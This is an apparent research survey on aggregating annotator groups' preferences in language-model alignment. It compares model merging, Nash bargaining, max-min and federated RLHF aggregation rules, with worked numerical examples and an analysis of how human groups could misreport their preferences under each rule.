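The first test used LLaMA 3.2-3B and film reviews. One model learned from preferences for positive reviews and the other from preferences for short ones. The coefficient for the positive-review model settled at 0.386. This mixture did better on the max-min objective than six mixtures with coefficients evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and better than a model trained on the pooled preferences.

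The second test used Qwen 2.5-7B and three models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The researchers compared MPO with an equal-weight merge of the three models' parameters and with MaxMin-RLHF. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against the reference model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, leaving out ties.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Lowest |
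|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge, β = 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| MPO, β = 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Equal merge, β = 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| MPO, β = 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum win rate in both settings, but its lead over the equal merge was 1.5 points at β = 0.1 and 3.1 points at β = 0.5. If the researchers used 400 prompts, as in the film-review test, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. At β = 0.1, MPO's small gain in helpfulness also came with a 6.3-point loss in harmlessness, and all three methods were less helpful than the reference model.

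The humour model's coefficient fell to almost zero at β = 0.1, as the derivation predicts when the other models already serve a group well enough. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness model's high score on the humour reward. But the GPT judges found that model's answers funnier than the reference model's only 46.3% of the time, so the two measures of humour disagreed.

At β = 0.5, the researchers also removed each model in turn. Without the helpfulness model, the helpfulness reward fell from 0.05 to −0.11, while harmlessness rose from 0.18 to 0.28 and humour from 0.19 to 0.29. Removing the humour model lowered harmlessness from 0.18 to 0.04, and removing the harmlessness model raised humour from 0.19 to 0.26.

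MPO avoids a new reinforcement learning run, but it has to keep every group model in memory because it mixes the models' output probabilities rather than their parameters. The developer must also recompute the coefficients whenever a group joins. If logits were linear in the parameters, the same coefficients would also give a max-min merge. Real networks depart from this linearity, as Shi and colleagues' three-way merge showed, so a developer who used MPO's coefficients to merge parameters would have to measure each group's reward again. The "groups" in these experiments were qualities of an answer, not people who disagreed.

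### Choosing new coefficients as the model writes

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same exchange of maximum and minimum while the model writes a response. The method, RMOD, samples several continuations from the reference model. For each objective, a separate network predicts the reward that the finished response would earn after each continuation. RMOD then finds the worst-case coefficients for these predictions, adds the continuation with the highest weighted score to the response, and repeats this for the next block of text.

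RMOD requires no group models, but the developer must train a prediction network for every objective. It spreads the weight across objectives when the KL penalty is strong and puts most of it on a single objective when the penalty is weak. Son and colleagues report that RMOD achieved higher worst-case rewards and win rates than their baselines on datasets with up to ten objectives.

Balancing the rewards within every response prevents good answers on one subject from hiding bad answers on another, but it can be inefficient overall. The Nash rule can have the same problem when a developer applies it prompt by prompt.

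### Deriving the Nash coefficients

For the Nash rule, let u_i be group i's average reward minus the KL penalty, and d_i its value at the disagreement point. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising

log(u₁ − d₁) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ)

The derivative of log(u_i − d_i) is the derivative of u_i divided by u_i − d_i. At the optimum, the policy therefore maximises a weighted sum in which group i has a weight of

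1/(u_i − d_i)

Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives the coefficients for the product of group policies. If two groups have gains of 0.2 and 0.8, their weights are 5 and 1.25, so their coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2.

The gains depend on the coefficients, so the developer has to find values of both that are consistent with each other. One way is to try some coefficients, measure the gains, move the coefficients part of the way towards the inverse gains, and repeat. This works only if some mixture leaves every group better off than at the disagreement point.

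Including the KL penalty in u_i also weakens scale invariance, because doubling a group's rewards does not double the penalty. To keep the invariance exact, the developer would have to double β for that group too, or measure the gains without the penalty.

These are welfare weights, and they match the merge coefficients only when the rewards are equally steep.

### Bargaining over each training step

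In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) applied Nash's rule to individual training steps. They trained one network on several tasks, whose gradients often pointed in different directions or had very different lengths. Adding up the gradients lets the longest one dominate.

Nash-MTL treats each task as a player. Let g_i be the direction that improves task i fastest, with a length equal to the rate of improvement. A small step Δ then improves task i by about g_i·Δ. The disagreement point is no change to the model. Nash-MTL looks for the step Δ, within a length limit, that maximises the sum of log(g_i·Δ) over all tasks.

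Making a helpful step longer always raises this sum, so the best step has the maximum length. At that point, the derivative of the sum must point in the same direction as Δ. Apart from its length, the step is therefore

Δ = α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ, where α_i = 1/(g_i·Δ)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

GᵀGα = 1/α

where the columns of G are the vectors g_i, and 1/α means the reciprocal of each entry of α. If the vectors are perpendicular, α_i is one divided by the length of g_i, so every task pulls with equal strength. If the other tasks' directions work against task i, its α_i rises to compensate, and if they help it, its α_i falls.

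With only two players, the bargained step always bisects the angle between their vectors. With more players, the step also depends on how many of them share a direction. For example, if three players have vectors of length one, two of them identical and the third perpendicular, a step of length one gives the identical players gains of 0.82 each and the third player 0.58. If the identical players counted as one, both sides would gain 0.71. An annotator group could therefore increase its influence by splitting in two, but this would not work under max-min.

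Navon and colleagues tested their bargaining method, Nash-MTL, on QM9, a dataset of molecular properties. Adding up the losses produced a model that was on average 178% worse than separate models for each property. The Nash-MTL model was still 62% worse, and a simpler scale-invariant method reached 78%. Most of the improvement over plain addition may therefore have come from ignoring the scale of the losses.

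The method needs a gradient for every task, which takes a lot of computation when there are many tasks. Updating α once every few steps made training up to ten times as fast on QM9, though in some cases performance dropped noticeably.

Nash bargaining over each training step does not necessarily give the same model as Nash bargaining over the final rewards. In the earlier quadratic example, the groups' own models are at (0, 0) and (1, 0). If training starts at (0.2, −1), each bargained step reduces the model's distance to both by the same amount. Training stops on the line between them with a coefficient of 0.37 for B, whereas applying the Nash rule to the final rewards gives 0.405. Training stops once it reaches a Pareto-optimal model because no further step can help every group, even if their gains so far are very unequal.

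### Task vectors of length 1 and 4

The same equation can set the coefficients for a merge, with task vectors in place of gradients. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's parameters and those of the model it started from. This substitution assumes that moving the merged model's parameters towards those of a group's model helps that group.

Suppose two groups have perpendicular task vectors of length 1 and 4. The average of the vectors points along (1, 4), while the bargained direction is (1, 1), because bargaining divides each vector by its length. For a step of length one, the gains are:

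| Direction of the step | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the task vectors | 0.24 | 3.88 |
| Nash bargain | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Max-min | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Averaging gives the highest total, 4.12, but group 1 gets only a quarter of its largest possible gain. Nash bargaining gives each group 71% of its largest possible gain. Which result is fairer depends on why group 2's vector is longer. If group 2's model just trained for more steps or at a higher learning rate, there is no reason to give the group more influence. But the vector may be longer because the group's members have more at stake, and bargaining does not take that into account.

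A full merge moves much further than a small step, so these gains are no longer accurate. Suppose each group's loss is the squared distance from the merged model to its own model. The gains over the starting model are then:

| Merge coefficients | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | −3.25 | 11.75 |
| 0.80 and 0.20, from the small-step bargain | 0.32 | 5.12 |
| 0.853 and 0.147, from the Nash rule applied to the full merge | 0.63 | 3.64 |

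The equal merge leaves group 1 worse off than the original model did, because it moves the model a distance of 2 in a direction that doesn't benefit that group. The small-step bargain avoids this but still gives group 2 more than the full Nash rule would.

Task vectors can be nearly perpendicular in practice. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, merged two Qwen3-8B agents trained on tasks of different difficulty. The cosine of the angle between their task vectors was 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means perpendicular. All the merging methods tested performed about equally well, and as well as joint training. When perpendicular vectors also have similar lengths, the bargained direction is almost the same as the average, so bargaining would add little. However, the task vectors of models trained for opposed annotator groups may not be perpendicular,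 and their angle cannot be predicted from this experiment.

### Bargaining between experts

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, used this equation to merge parts of a single network. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to some of them. Their method, NAMEx, combines the experts' parameters instead.

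The method starts from a base expert and computes the vector from it to each other expert. It uses these vectors to solve GᵀGα = 1/α for the coefficients α, moves the base expert in the bargained direction and passes the result to the next layer. A second step uses the router's weights to adjust the merged expert for each input.

NAMEx performed slightly better than EP-CAMEx, an earlier merging method that weights the experts equally in the corresponding step. Bargaining at every layer raised accuracy from 75.8% to 77.8% on RTE, a language-understanding test, and from 83.2% to 84.3% on ImageNet. In the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-MoE, with one standard router and no fine-tuning, the gains on three benchmarks were between 0.07 and 0.25 points.

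NAMEx did not always beat ordinary routing. In the larger of two language-modelling tests, its perplexity was 36.2, compared with 35.6 for a model that sent each piece of text to two experts (lower is better). NAMEx beat that model only with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Computing new coefficients at every layer also took 4.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 for computing them once.

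Changing the disagreement point in NAMEx from no update to the ordinary average had almost no effect on the DeepSeek-MoE results. The bargainers are experts inside a network and don't represent groups of people. Each expert's "gain" is movement towards its own parameters. The result is therefore only weak evidence about annotator groups, for whom the disagreement point can determine who benefits.

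### Has anyone merged annotator groups' models this way?

No one appears to have published an experiment that merges models of annotator groups by a bargaining rule. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) covers Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian welfare for several parties, but it learns a new policy from their rewards instead of merging existing ones. *MAPES* (2026) merges models trained for different values, but uses neither bargaining nor max-min. For each parameter, it gives more weight to models whose changes agree strongly with their own direction of improvement. The weights range from 1 to 2 and do not depend on which value the merged model serves worst.

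*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats demographic groups as the bargainers, but they bargain over the weights of training examples. For each group, the researchers compute how changing these weights would affect the model's errors on a small validation set. They then solve the same equation as Nash-MTL to find a change that helps every group, and prove that the equation still applies when some groups' directions of change are combinations of others'. Training switches to a chosen fairness goal after 15 of 50 passes through the data.

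Bargaining had mixed effects on the worst group's AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On bank-marketing data, adding bargaining to a method that narrows the gap between age groups raised the worst group's AUC from 0.686 to 0.764. On credit-default data, adding it to a worst-group method lowered that AUC from 0.674 to 0.650, a drop that Zeng and colleagues attribute to noisy validation data. On a crime dataset, the algorithm often failed to find a change that helped every group.

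### What merging does to demographic subgroups

The most direct measurements of how merging affects groups of people come from classification. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) used 6,898 short texts labelled for hate speech and for gender or race. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2-7B on each subgroup's texts, then multiplied all the task vectors by one shared coefficient and added them to the original model. They compared the merged model with one fine-tuned on all subgroups together.

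Accuracy was similar. Fairness improved for five of seven gender subgroups and three of eight race subgroups, as measured by differences in how often the classifier flagged texts and how often it made errors. For gender, a coefficient of 0.2 gave the highest accuracy but larger disparities. From about 0.3 upwards, the disparities shrank and accuracy stayed competitive.

The researchers also tried adding one subgroup's task vector to the jointly trained model. Adding the vector for men reduced the average disparity across gender subgroups, but women still had lower accuracy and no consistent improvement in fairness. Adding the vector for women raised accuracy for trans women and tended to worsen the fairness measures for men. Adding the vector for Native Americans increased the average disparity across race subgroups, while accuracy stayed about the same. Raising one group's merge coefficient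 can therefore hurt other groups or fail to reduce disparities.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derived a bound on the difference in flagging rates:

difference ≤ 2L · (|λ₁ − 1| · ‖τ₁‖ + … + |λₙ − 1| · ‖τₙ‖)

Here τ_i is a subgroup's task vector and L limits how quickly the classifier's scores can change with its parameters. Changing a coefficient can therefore do more harm when the task vector is long. But the proof assumes that a balanced merge has no disparity, and whether this is true is much of what a developer would want to know. The proof also requires the coefficients to sum to the number of groups. A shared coefficient would then have to equal 1, so the bound does not strictly cover the experiment that varied it from 0 to 1.

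*FairMerging*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that merging can widen gaps between subgroups even when average accuracy remains competitive. Its bound on the fairness gap depends on how far merging moves the parameters from the target model and how unevenly that movement affects the subgroups' losses. The earlier example with quadratic rewards illustrates both factors. The equal merge is equally far from both groups' optima but lowers group B's reward more, because group B's reward is steeper. Doubling the distance would make the gap between the groups' losses four times as large.

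*FairMerging* first makes the target model less sensitive to changes in its parameters. It then optimises the coefficients for fairness, after making the task vectors perpendicular and normalising them. This substantially reduced unfairness across several datasets and merging methods while keeping performance competitive.

These studies measure how accurately and evenly a classifier treats subgroups, not how well a model satisfies their preferences. In hate-speech detection, each prediction is compared with a single label, so a classifier can improve for one group without getting worse for another. If the groups wanted opposite answers, an improvement for one would make the model worse for the other.

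## Federated RLHF on opinion surveys: average, minimum and adaptive aggregation

A direct way to compare the rules is to train the same language model several times, changing only the formula that combines the groups' scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) does this with countries as the groups. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adds US demographic groups and two more models.

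Both studies use federated training, in which each group keeps its preference data to itself. A central server trains the model and receives only the groups' scores.

### How the groups score an answer

The questions come from opinion surveys. Those for countries are from GlobalOpinionQA, which Ramesh and colleagues also used. OpinionQA records the answers of US groups defined by traits such as religion, income and party. The model either predicts what share of people would choose each option or ranks the options by popularity. Each round of training has three steps:

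1. The server sends the model's answers to every group.
2. Each group compares the answers with its own members' opinions and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each.
3. The server combines the groups' scores for each answer into one reward and updates the model with PPO and a KL penalty.

The prompts ask about "a typical group" without naming one, so a single answer has to serve every group, unlike in Ramesh and colleagues' test.

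In *APPA*, the score for a prediction is one minus its distance from the group's own distribution of answers. For countries, this distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For US groups, it is the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a near miss on an ordered scale less than a distant one. Rankings get a "Borda score" (different from the Borda count), which gives credit for each option in exactly the right place. With four options, the places are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so if a group's order is B, C, A, D and the model answers B, A, C, D, the score is 0.5. A random order of four options scores 0.25 on average.

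Every group's score comes from the same formula, and a score of 1 always means a perfect match. The scores therefore share a zero and a unit, unlike rewards learned from comparisons. But the scores measure how accurately the model reproduces a group's opinions, and people may not want a chatbot to echo their opinions.

Many countries answered only some of the questions, so a small network predicts each group's answers from a few examples. In *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the groups train copies of this network on their own data, and the server repeatedly averages the copies' parameters, weighting each group by the size of its dataset. The scorer is therefore also made by merging weights. On groups left out of training, it performed about 4% better than a version trained on pooled data.

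### The four formulas

Let r_g be group g's score for an answer and N the number of groups.

| Rule | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|
| Average | (r₁ + … + r_N)/N |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, r_N) |
| Maximum | max(r₁, …, r_N) |
| Adaptive | log((exp(α₁r₁) + … + exp(α_N r_N))/N) |

The adaptive rule modifies Park and colleagues' formula by giving each group its own exponent. The exponents depend on h_g, a running average of the group's past scores. In *APPA*, each round sets h_g to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the group's latest average over all questions. The exponents are then

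α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / (exp((1 − h₁)/T) + … + exp((1 − h_N)/T)), with T = 0.1

They are positive and sum to one. A group whose past average is 0.1 lower than another's gets an exponent 2.7 times as large.

The server uses this formula only while the groups' scores are unequal, and switches to the plain average once a fairness index reaches a threshold, 0.9 in the 2025 comparison and 0.99 in *APPA*. For each question, the server divides the standard deviation of the groups' scores by their mean to get the coefficient of variation, CoV. The index is the average of 1/(1 + CoV²) over all questions. If two groups score 0.9 and 0.7 on a question, this term is 0.985, and if they score 1 and 0, it is 0.5. The index doesn't measure how high the scores are, so it equals 1 even if every group scores 0.1.

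### The adaptive rule is close to a soft minimum

When x is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x and log(1 + x) is close to x. With many groups the exponents are small, so the adaptive reward is roughly

(α₁r₁ + … + α_N r_N)/N

This is a weighted mean of the scores, divided by N. The division shrinks all the rewards by the same factor, which should matter little because the researchers rescale the rewards in each batch before updating the model.

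Suppose nine groups have past and current averages of 0.8 and a tenth has 0.7. The tenth group's exponent α_g is 0.23 and the others' are 0.085. Srewa and colleagues show that a group's exact influence on the update is proportional to α_g · exp(α_g r_g). This gives the tenth group 25% of the total, instead of the 23% it would get from α_g alone. The exponential form therefore adds little, and the protection for badly served groups comes from the past scores. Because the exponents are positive, the exponential form also slightly favours groups that already like the answer, as Park and colleagues' formula does for positive α.

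We can also derive which welfare rule these weights serve. Let R_g be group g's average score over all questions, and suppose h_g has settled at R_g. The weights α_g are then exactly the derivatives of

−T · log((exp(−R₁/T) + … + exp(−R_N/T))/N)

This is Park and colleagues' formula with α set to −1/T = −10 and applied to the groups' average scores. The adaptive rule therefore approximately maximises a soft minimum of those scores. If the worst-off group's score is 0.02 below another group's, its weight is only 1.2 times as large, so the rule acts almost like averaging. If the gap is 0.2, its weight is more than seven times as large.

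Past scores lose half their influence after about three rounds, so a group soon loses its extra weight once it catches up. In GR-DPO, the group would keep that weight.

### Results for one model

The 2025 comparison used Gemma-2-2B and first fine-tuned it on survey answers. When the server then used Borda scores as the reward for the ranking task, the results were:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
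|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The worst-served country scored highest under averaging and lowest under the minimum rule, although the differences are small. The study's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its results table lists that figure as the average.

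In some prediction tests, the adaptive rule probably never took effect. The fine-tuned model already had a fairness index of 0.97 on cosine similarity, above the threshold of 0.9, so the server would have used the plain average from the beginning. Consistent with this, the adaptive and average models trained with cosine similarity as the reward had identical scores on a separate test of ranking agreement, 0.28 on average and 0.19 for the worst-served country.

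### Results for three models

*APPA* compares the average, minimum and adaptive rules on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. Each cell gives the average score, then the score of the worst-served group.

| Task and model | Before PPO | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, prediction, Gemma | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
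| Countries, prediction, Llama | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, prediction, Qwen | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, ranking, Qwen | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
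| US groups, prediction, Gemma | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US groups, prediction, Llama | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, ranking, Qwen | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

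Srewa and colleagues report that the adaptive rule raised the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. This figure comes from Gemma's ranking of countries' answers, where the adaptive rule scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. Averaging did unusually badly there, falling below the 0.434 that Gemma scored before any fine-tuning. The adaptive rule improved on that earlier score by 6%.

For Gemma and Llama, averaging matched or slightly beat the minimum rule in the country prediction task, both on average and for the worst-served country. It also gave the highest average score when Gemma ranked US groups' answers. But in the ranking tasks, the minimum rule always served the worst-off group better than averaging did.

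In one exception to the adaptive rule's lead, the minimum rule averaged 0.823 against the adaptive rule's 0.780 when Qwen predicted US groups' answers. The researchers suggest that the adaptive weights may be unable to steer such a small model because it responds too weakly to the reward.

For US rankings, the worst-served group's scores are close to those of a random ordering of four options. With Gemma and Qwen, that group's score was highest before PPO, when the model had learned only the most common answer across all groups.

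### A minimum on every question is a different rule

In all six tests on countries' answers, the adaptive rule gave the worst-served country a higher score than the minimum rule did. This is surprising, since the minimum rule is supposed to protect that country above all.

This is partly because the server takes the minimum across groups separately for each question, while the reported worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. Suppose a model's answers give two groups scores of (1, 0) on one question and (0, 1) on another. The minimum is 0 on both questions, but each group averages 0.5. A model that scores (0.1, 0.1) on both questions has a higher minimum on each, so minimum aggregation favors it even though each group averages only 0.1.

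The worst group's average is always at least as high as the average of the per-question minimums. Raising the average of the minimums therefore guarantees that group a certain average, but it can rule out trades between questions that would raise every group's average.

The loss is smaller in a realistic ranking example. Suppose one group's order is A, B, C, D and another's is B, C, D, A. Copying either order scores 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The order with the highest minimum is A, C, D, B, which scores 0.4 and 0.5. If a second question reverses the groups' positions, maximizing the minimum on each question gives each group an average of 0.45, whereas copying a different group's order on each question would give each an average of 0.5.

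Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe the general problem: a non-linear rule such as the minimum may select different policies depending on whether a developer applies it to each step, each complete episode or the long-run average. A weighted sum selects the same policy in all three cases. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy earns more on both objectives in the long run but scores zero in every episode.

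The right version depends on whether good answers can make up for bad ones. Mertens and colleagues give the example of workers exposed to toxic substances, who can be harmed by one large dose or by many small ones. A per-question minimum suits cases where a single answer could do serious harm. The group's average is the better measure if the group mostly cares about how well the model serves it overall.

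MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' method, finds the group with the lowest average, so these results do not show that the adaptive rule beats it. The adaptive rule sets its weights from the groups' averages, which makes it closer to MaxMin-RLHF than the minimum rule is.

The fairness index has the same ambiguity. *PluralLLM* computes it from the groups' averages, which gives 1 when two groups score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two questions. The later studies compute it for each question, which gives 0.5. This may be why the index for countries' predictions was about 0.97 under averaging and above 0.999 under the minimum rule, even though Gemma's and Llama's average and worst-group scores were almost the same under both. The gap between the two rules was 0.030 for all three models, which the researchers do not discuss.

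### Other explanations

The choice between per-question and overall minimums probably does not explain the whole result. On countries' predictions, the adaptive and minimum models both had a fairness index above 0.999, so the countries' scores for the same question were usually within a few per cent of one another. The adaptive model's average was 0.014 to 0.027 higher, which suggests that it also had a higher per-question minimum, the quantity the minimum rule was meant to maximise.

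One possible reason is noise. The lowest of many scores may belong to a group whose opinions the scorer predicted badly, and that error then determines the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues found a related weakness in max-min training when a group's reward model was trained on little data.

The minimum can also give the model too little guidance. On a question that divides many countries, every ranking the model produces may score zero for at least one country. All the rankings then get the same reward, even though their average scores would still differ.

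Averaging should produce the highest average score, but it did so in only one of *APPA*'s twelve combinations of model, dataset and task. With Qwen's predictions for countries, it slightly lowered the average score, while both other rules raised it by at least 0.08. How well training worked therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of welfare rule. Neither study reports how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

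### Predicted answers in place of people

The same predicted survey answers serve as both the training target and the test, so a model can score well by reproducing the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer makes small groups look too much like large ones, both the training and the results will understate the conflict between them.

Some tests also had little inequality to correct. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma's prediction score for its worst-served country was only 0.01 below the average. The gap was larger for US groups, at 0.105. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data may make agreement between countries relatively easy.

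All the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and every task was multiple choice. A model that predicts a distribution can also divide its probability between opposing views, which gives it more room to compromise than a chatbot that must either answer a request or refuse it.

The adaptive rule would also be easy to manipulate if groups acted strategically. The server has no access to their data, so it cannot check their scores. A group that subtracted 0.1 from every score would get about 2.7 times as much weight relative to the others, without changing which answers it preferred.

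## The same two groups under every rule

In the federated experiments, it was hard to separate the effect of each rule from how well training happened to work. An example with exact scores avoids this. Suppose 80% of people belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and the groups score three responses to a prompt as follows:

| Response | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
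| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model can mix responses, there is no KL penalty, and the disagreement point is zero for both groups.

If the sum weights each group by its population, response a wins with 0.8, compared with 0.6 for c and 0.2 for b, and the minority gets nothing. If each group counts once, c has the highest sum, 1.2 compared with 1 for a or b. Response c is also the max-min choice, because no mixture gives both groups more than 0.6, and it has the highest Nash product, 0.36.

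The Nash rule can take population into account by using the groups' shares as exponents. If the policy gives a with probability q and c otherwise, the rule maximises

0.8 log(0.6 + 0.4q) + 0.2 log(0.6 − 0.6q)

This is highest at q = 0.5, where the majority gets 0.8 and the minority 0.3.

Protecting the minority lowers what a person drawn at random from the population can expect, from 0.8 with a to 0.7 with the even mixture of a and c, and to 0.6 with c.

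### Changing the scale of one group's scores

Dividing or multiplying all the minority's scores by three changes what some of the rules select, even though the minority still prefers the same responses and mixtures.

| Rule | Minority's scores divided by 3 | Original scores | Minority's scores multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weighted by population | a | a | c |
| Sum, each group counting once | a | c | b |
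| Max-min | 55% b, 45% c | c | 55% a, 45% c |
| Nash, each group counting once | c | c | c |
| Nash, weighted by population | 50% a, 50% c | 50% a, 50% c | 50% a, 50% c |

As in the tariff example, larger scores help a group under the sum, hurt it under max-min and make no difference under the Nash rule. Dividing the minority's scores by three makes that group look badly off, so max-min shifts the policy towards b until both groups' scores are 0.27.

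If the minority really has three times as much at stake, b produces the most welfare when the groups count equally. If the minority just uses the rating scale differently, the equal sum unfairly favors it.

A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons ranks a first with the original scores. If the minority's scores triple, the population-weighted sum switches to c, but the reward model still ranks a first because a wins 51% of its comparisons with c.

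### Which misreports pay

Suppose that the original scores are true and the minority lies about the scale of its scores. Under the equal sum, tripling them raises its true reward from 0.6 to 1 and leaves the majority with nothing. Under max-min, the same lie lowers the minority's true reward to 0.27, but dividing its scores by three raises it to 0.82. Neither lie has any effect under the Nash rule.

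Annotators who only compare responses can still misreport the scale of their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a minority member with the original scores chooses b over a 73% of the time. Choosing b 95% of the time would triple the inferred reward gap, and choosing it 58% of the time would divide the gap by three. A developer would find it hard to distinguish that deliberate understatement from carelessness.

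Other lies do work under the Nash rule. If the minority reports a reward of 0.41 for c instead of 0.6, the rule selects 15% b and 85% c, and the minority's true reward rises from 0.60 to 0.66. But if the majority also tells this lie, c has a lower reported reward for both groups than an even mixture of a and b. The rule then selects that mixture, and each group gets 0.5.

A group can also lie about its zero point. If the disagreement point stays fixed at zero and the minority subtracts 0.3 from all its scores, the rule gives b 12.5% of the time and the minority gets 0.65.

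*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) measures how much a voter can gain by lying when a group divides a budget between projects. Dividing probability between responses is the same mathematical problem. Under the Nash rule, no voter can more than double their utility by lying, provided utilities are never negative. Under the egalitarian rule, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of options. This bound offers little protection for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses.

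The egalitarian rule can reward a voter for hiding a preference. In one of their examples, seven voters list the projects they like. Two list only a, three list a and b, one lists b and c, and one lists only c. The rule divides the budget equally between a and c, so the voter who likes b and c gets half the budget spent on projects they like. If that voter claims to like only b, each project gets a third of the budget, so two-thirds goes to projects the voter likes. Project c still gets money because another voter listed it. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes a similar tactic in haggling, where people play down the value of what they receive and exaggerate the value of what they give up.

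In simulations, Aziz and colleagues found that voters could almost always gain by lying under either rule, but never by much under the Nash rule. In their setting, voters cannot gain by lying when the option with the highest total is chosen, but only because they give yes-or-no answers and so cannot exaggerate.

Numerical scores remove that safety. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which the same lie works under both the sum and max-min. Response A scores ½ on each of two features, while response B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One labeller cares only about the first feature. With honest reports, the sum selects A if the other labeller cares only about the second feature, and max-min selects A if the other labeller cares about both equally. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, both rules select B, and that labeller's reward rises from ½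 to ¾. In a more extreme example, a lie by a labeller with almost nothing at stake makes the sum select a response that is nearly worthless to everyone.

Putting all the groups' rewards on the same scale does not solve this. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies training that maximises the sum of rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Every group's rewards must be non-negative and have the same total or the same maximum. Even then, a group that gives its least favourite response a reward above zero can always gain by reporting a lower reward for it.

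They also tested two lies on merged LLaMA-2 7B models, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. A group gained by overstating its membership and by exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. With payments like those Park and colleagues proposed, each group did best by reporting honestly in every case. However, calculating the exact payments requires an extra training run for each group, and the method does not work for max-min or the Nash product, because neither is a sum of the groups' rewards.

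*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) instead proposes adjusting each labeller's weight over time. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, this approach tries to identify the most accurate labeller, which makes more sense when there is a right answer to find than when groups want different things.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, on which Kleine Buening and colleagues base their proof, implies that a rule can be immune to lies only if it always follows one fixed person or always chooses between the same two options. Allowing randomness adds only lotteries over such rules.

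### Merging the two groups' models

The result of merging the two groups' models depends on whether the developer trained them with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a, b and c equally often, the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1 for both groups, and logits are linear in the parameters. The majority's model gives a 98% of the time, and the minority's model gives b 98% of the time. Each gives c less than 2% of the time, but merging them with equal weights produces a model that gives c 58% of the time and a and b 21% each.

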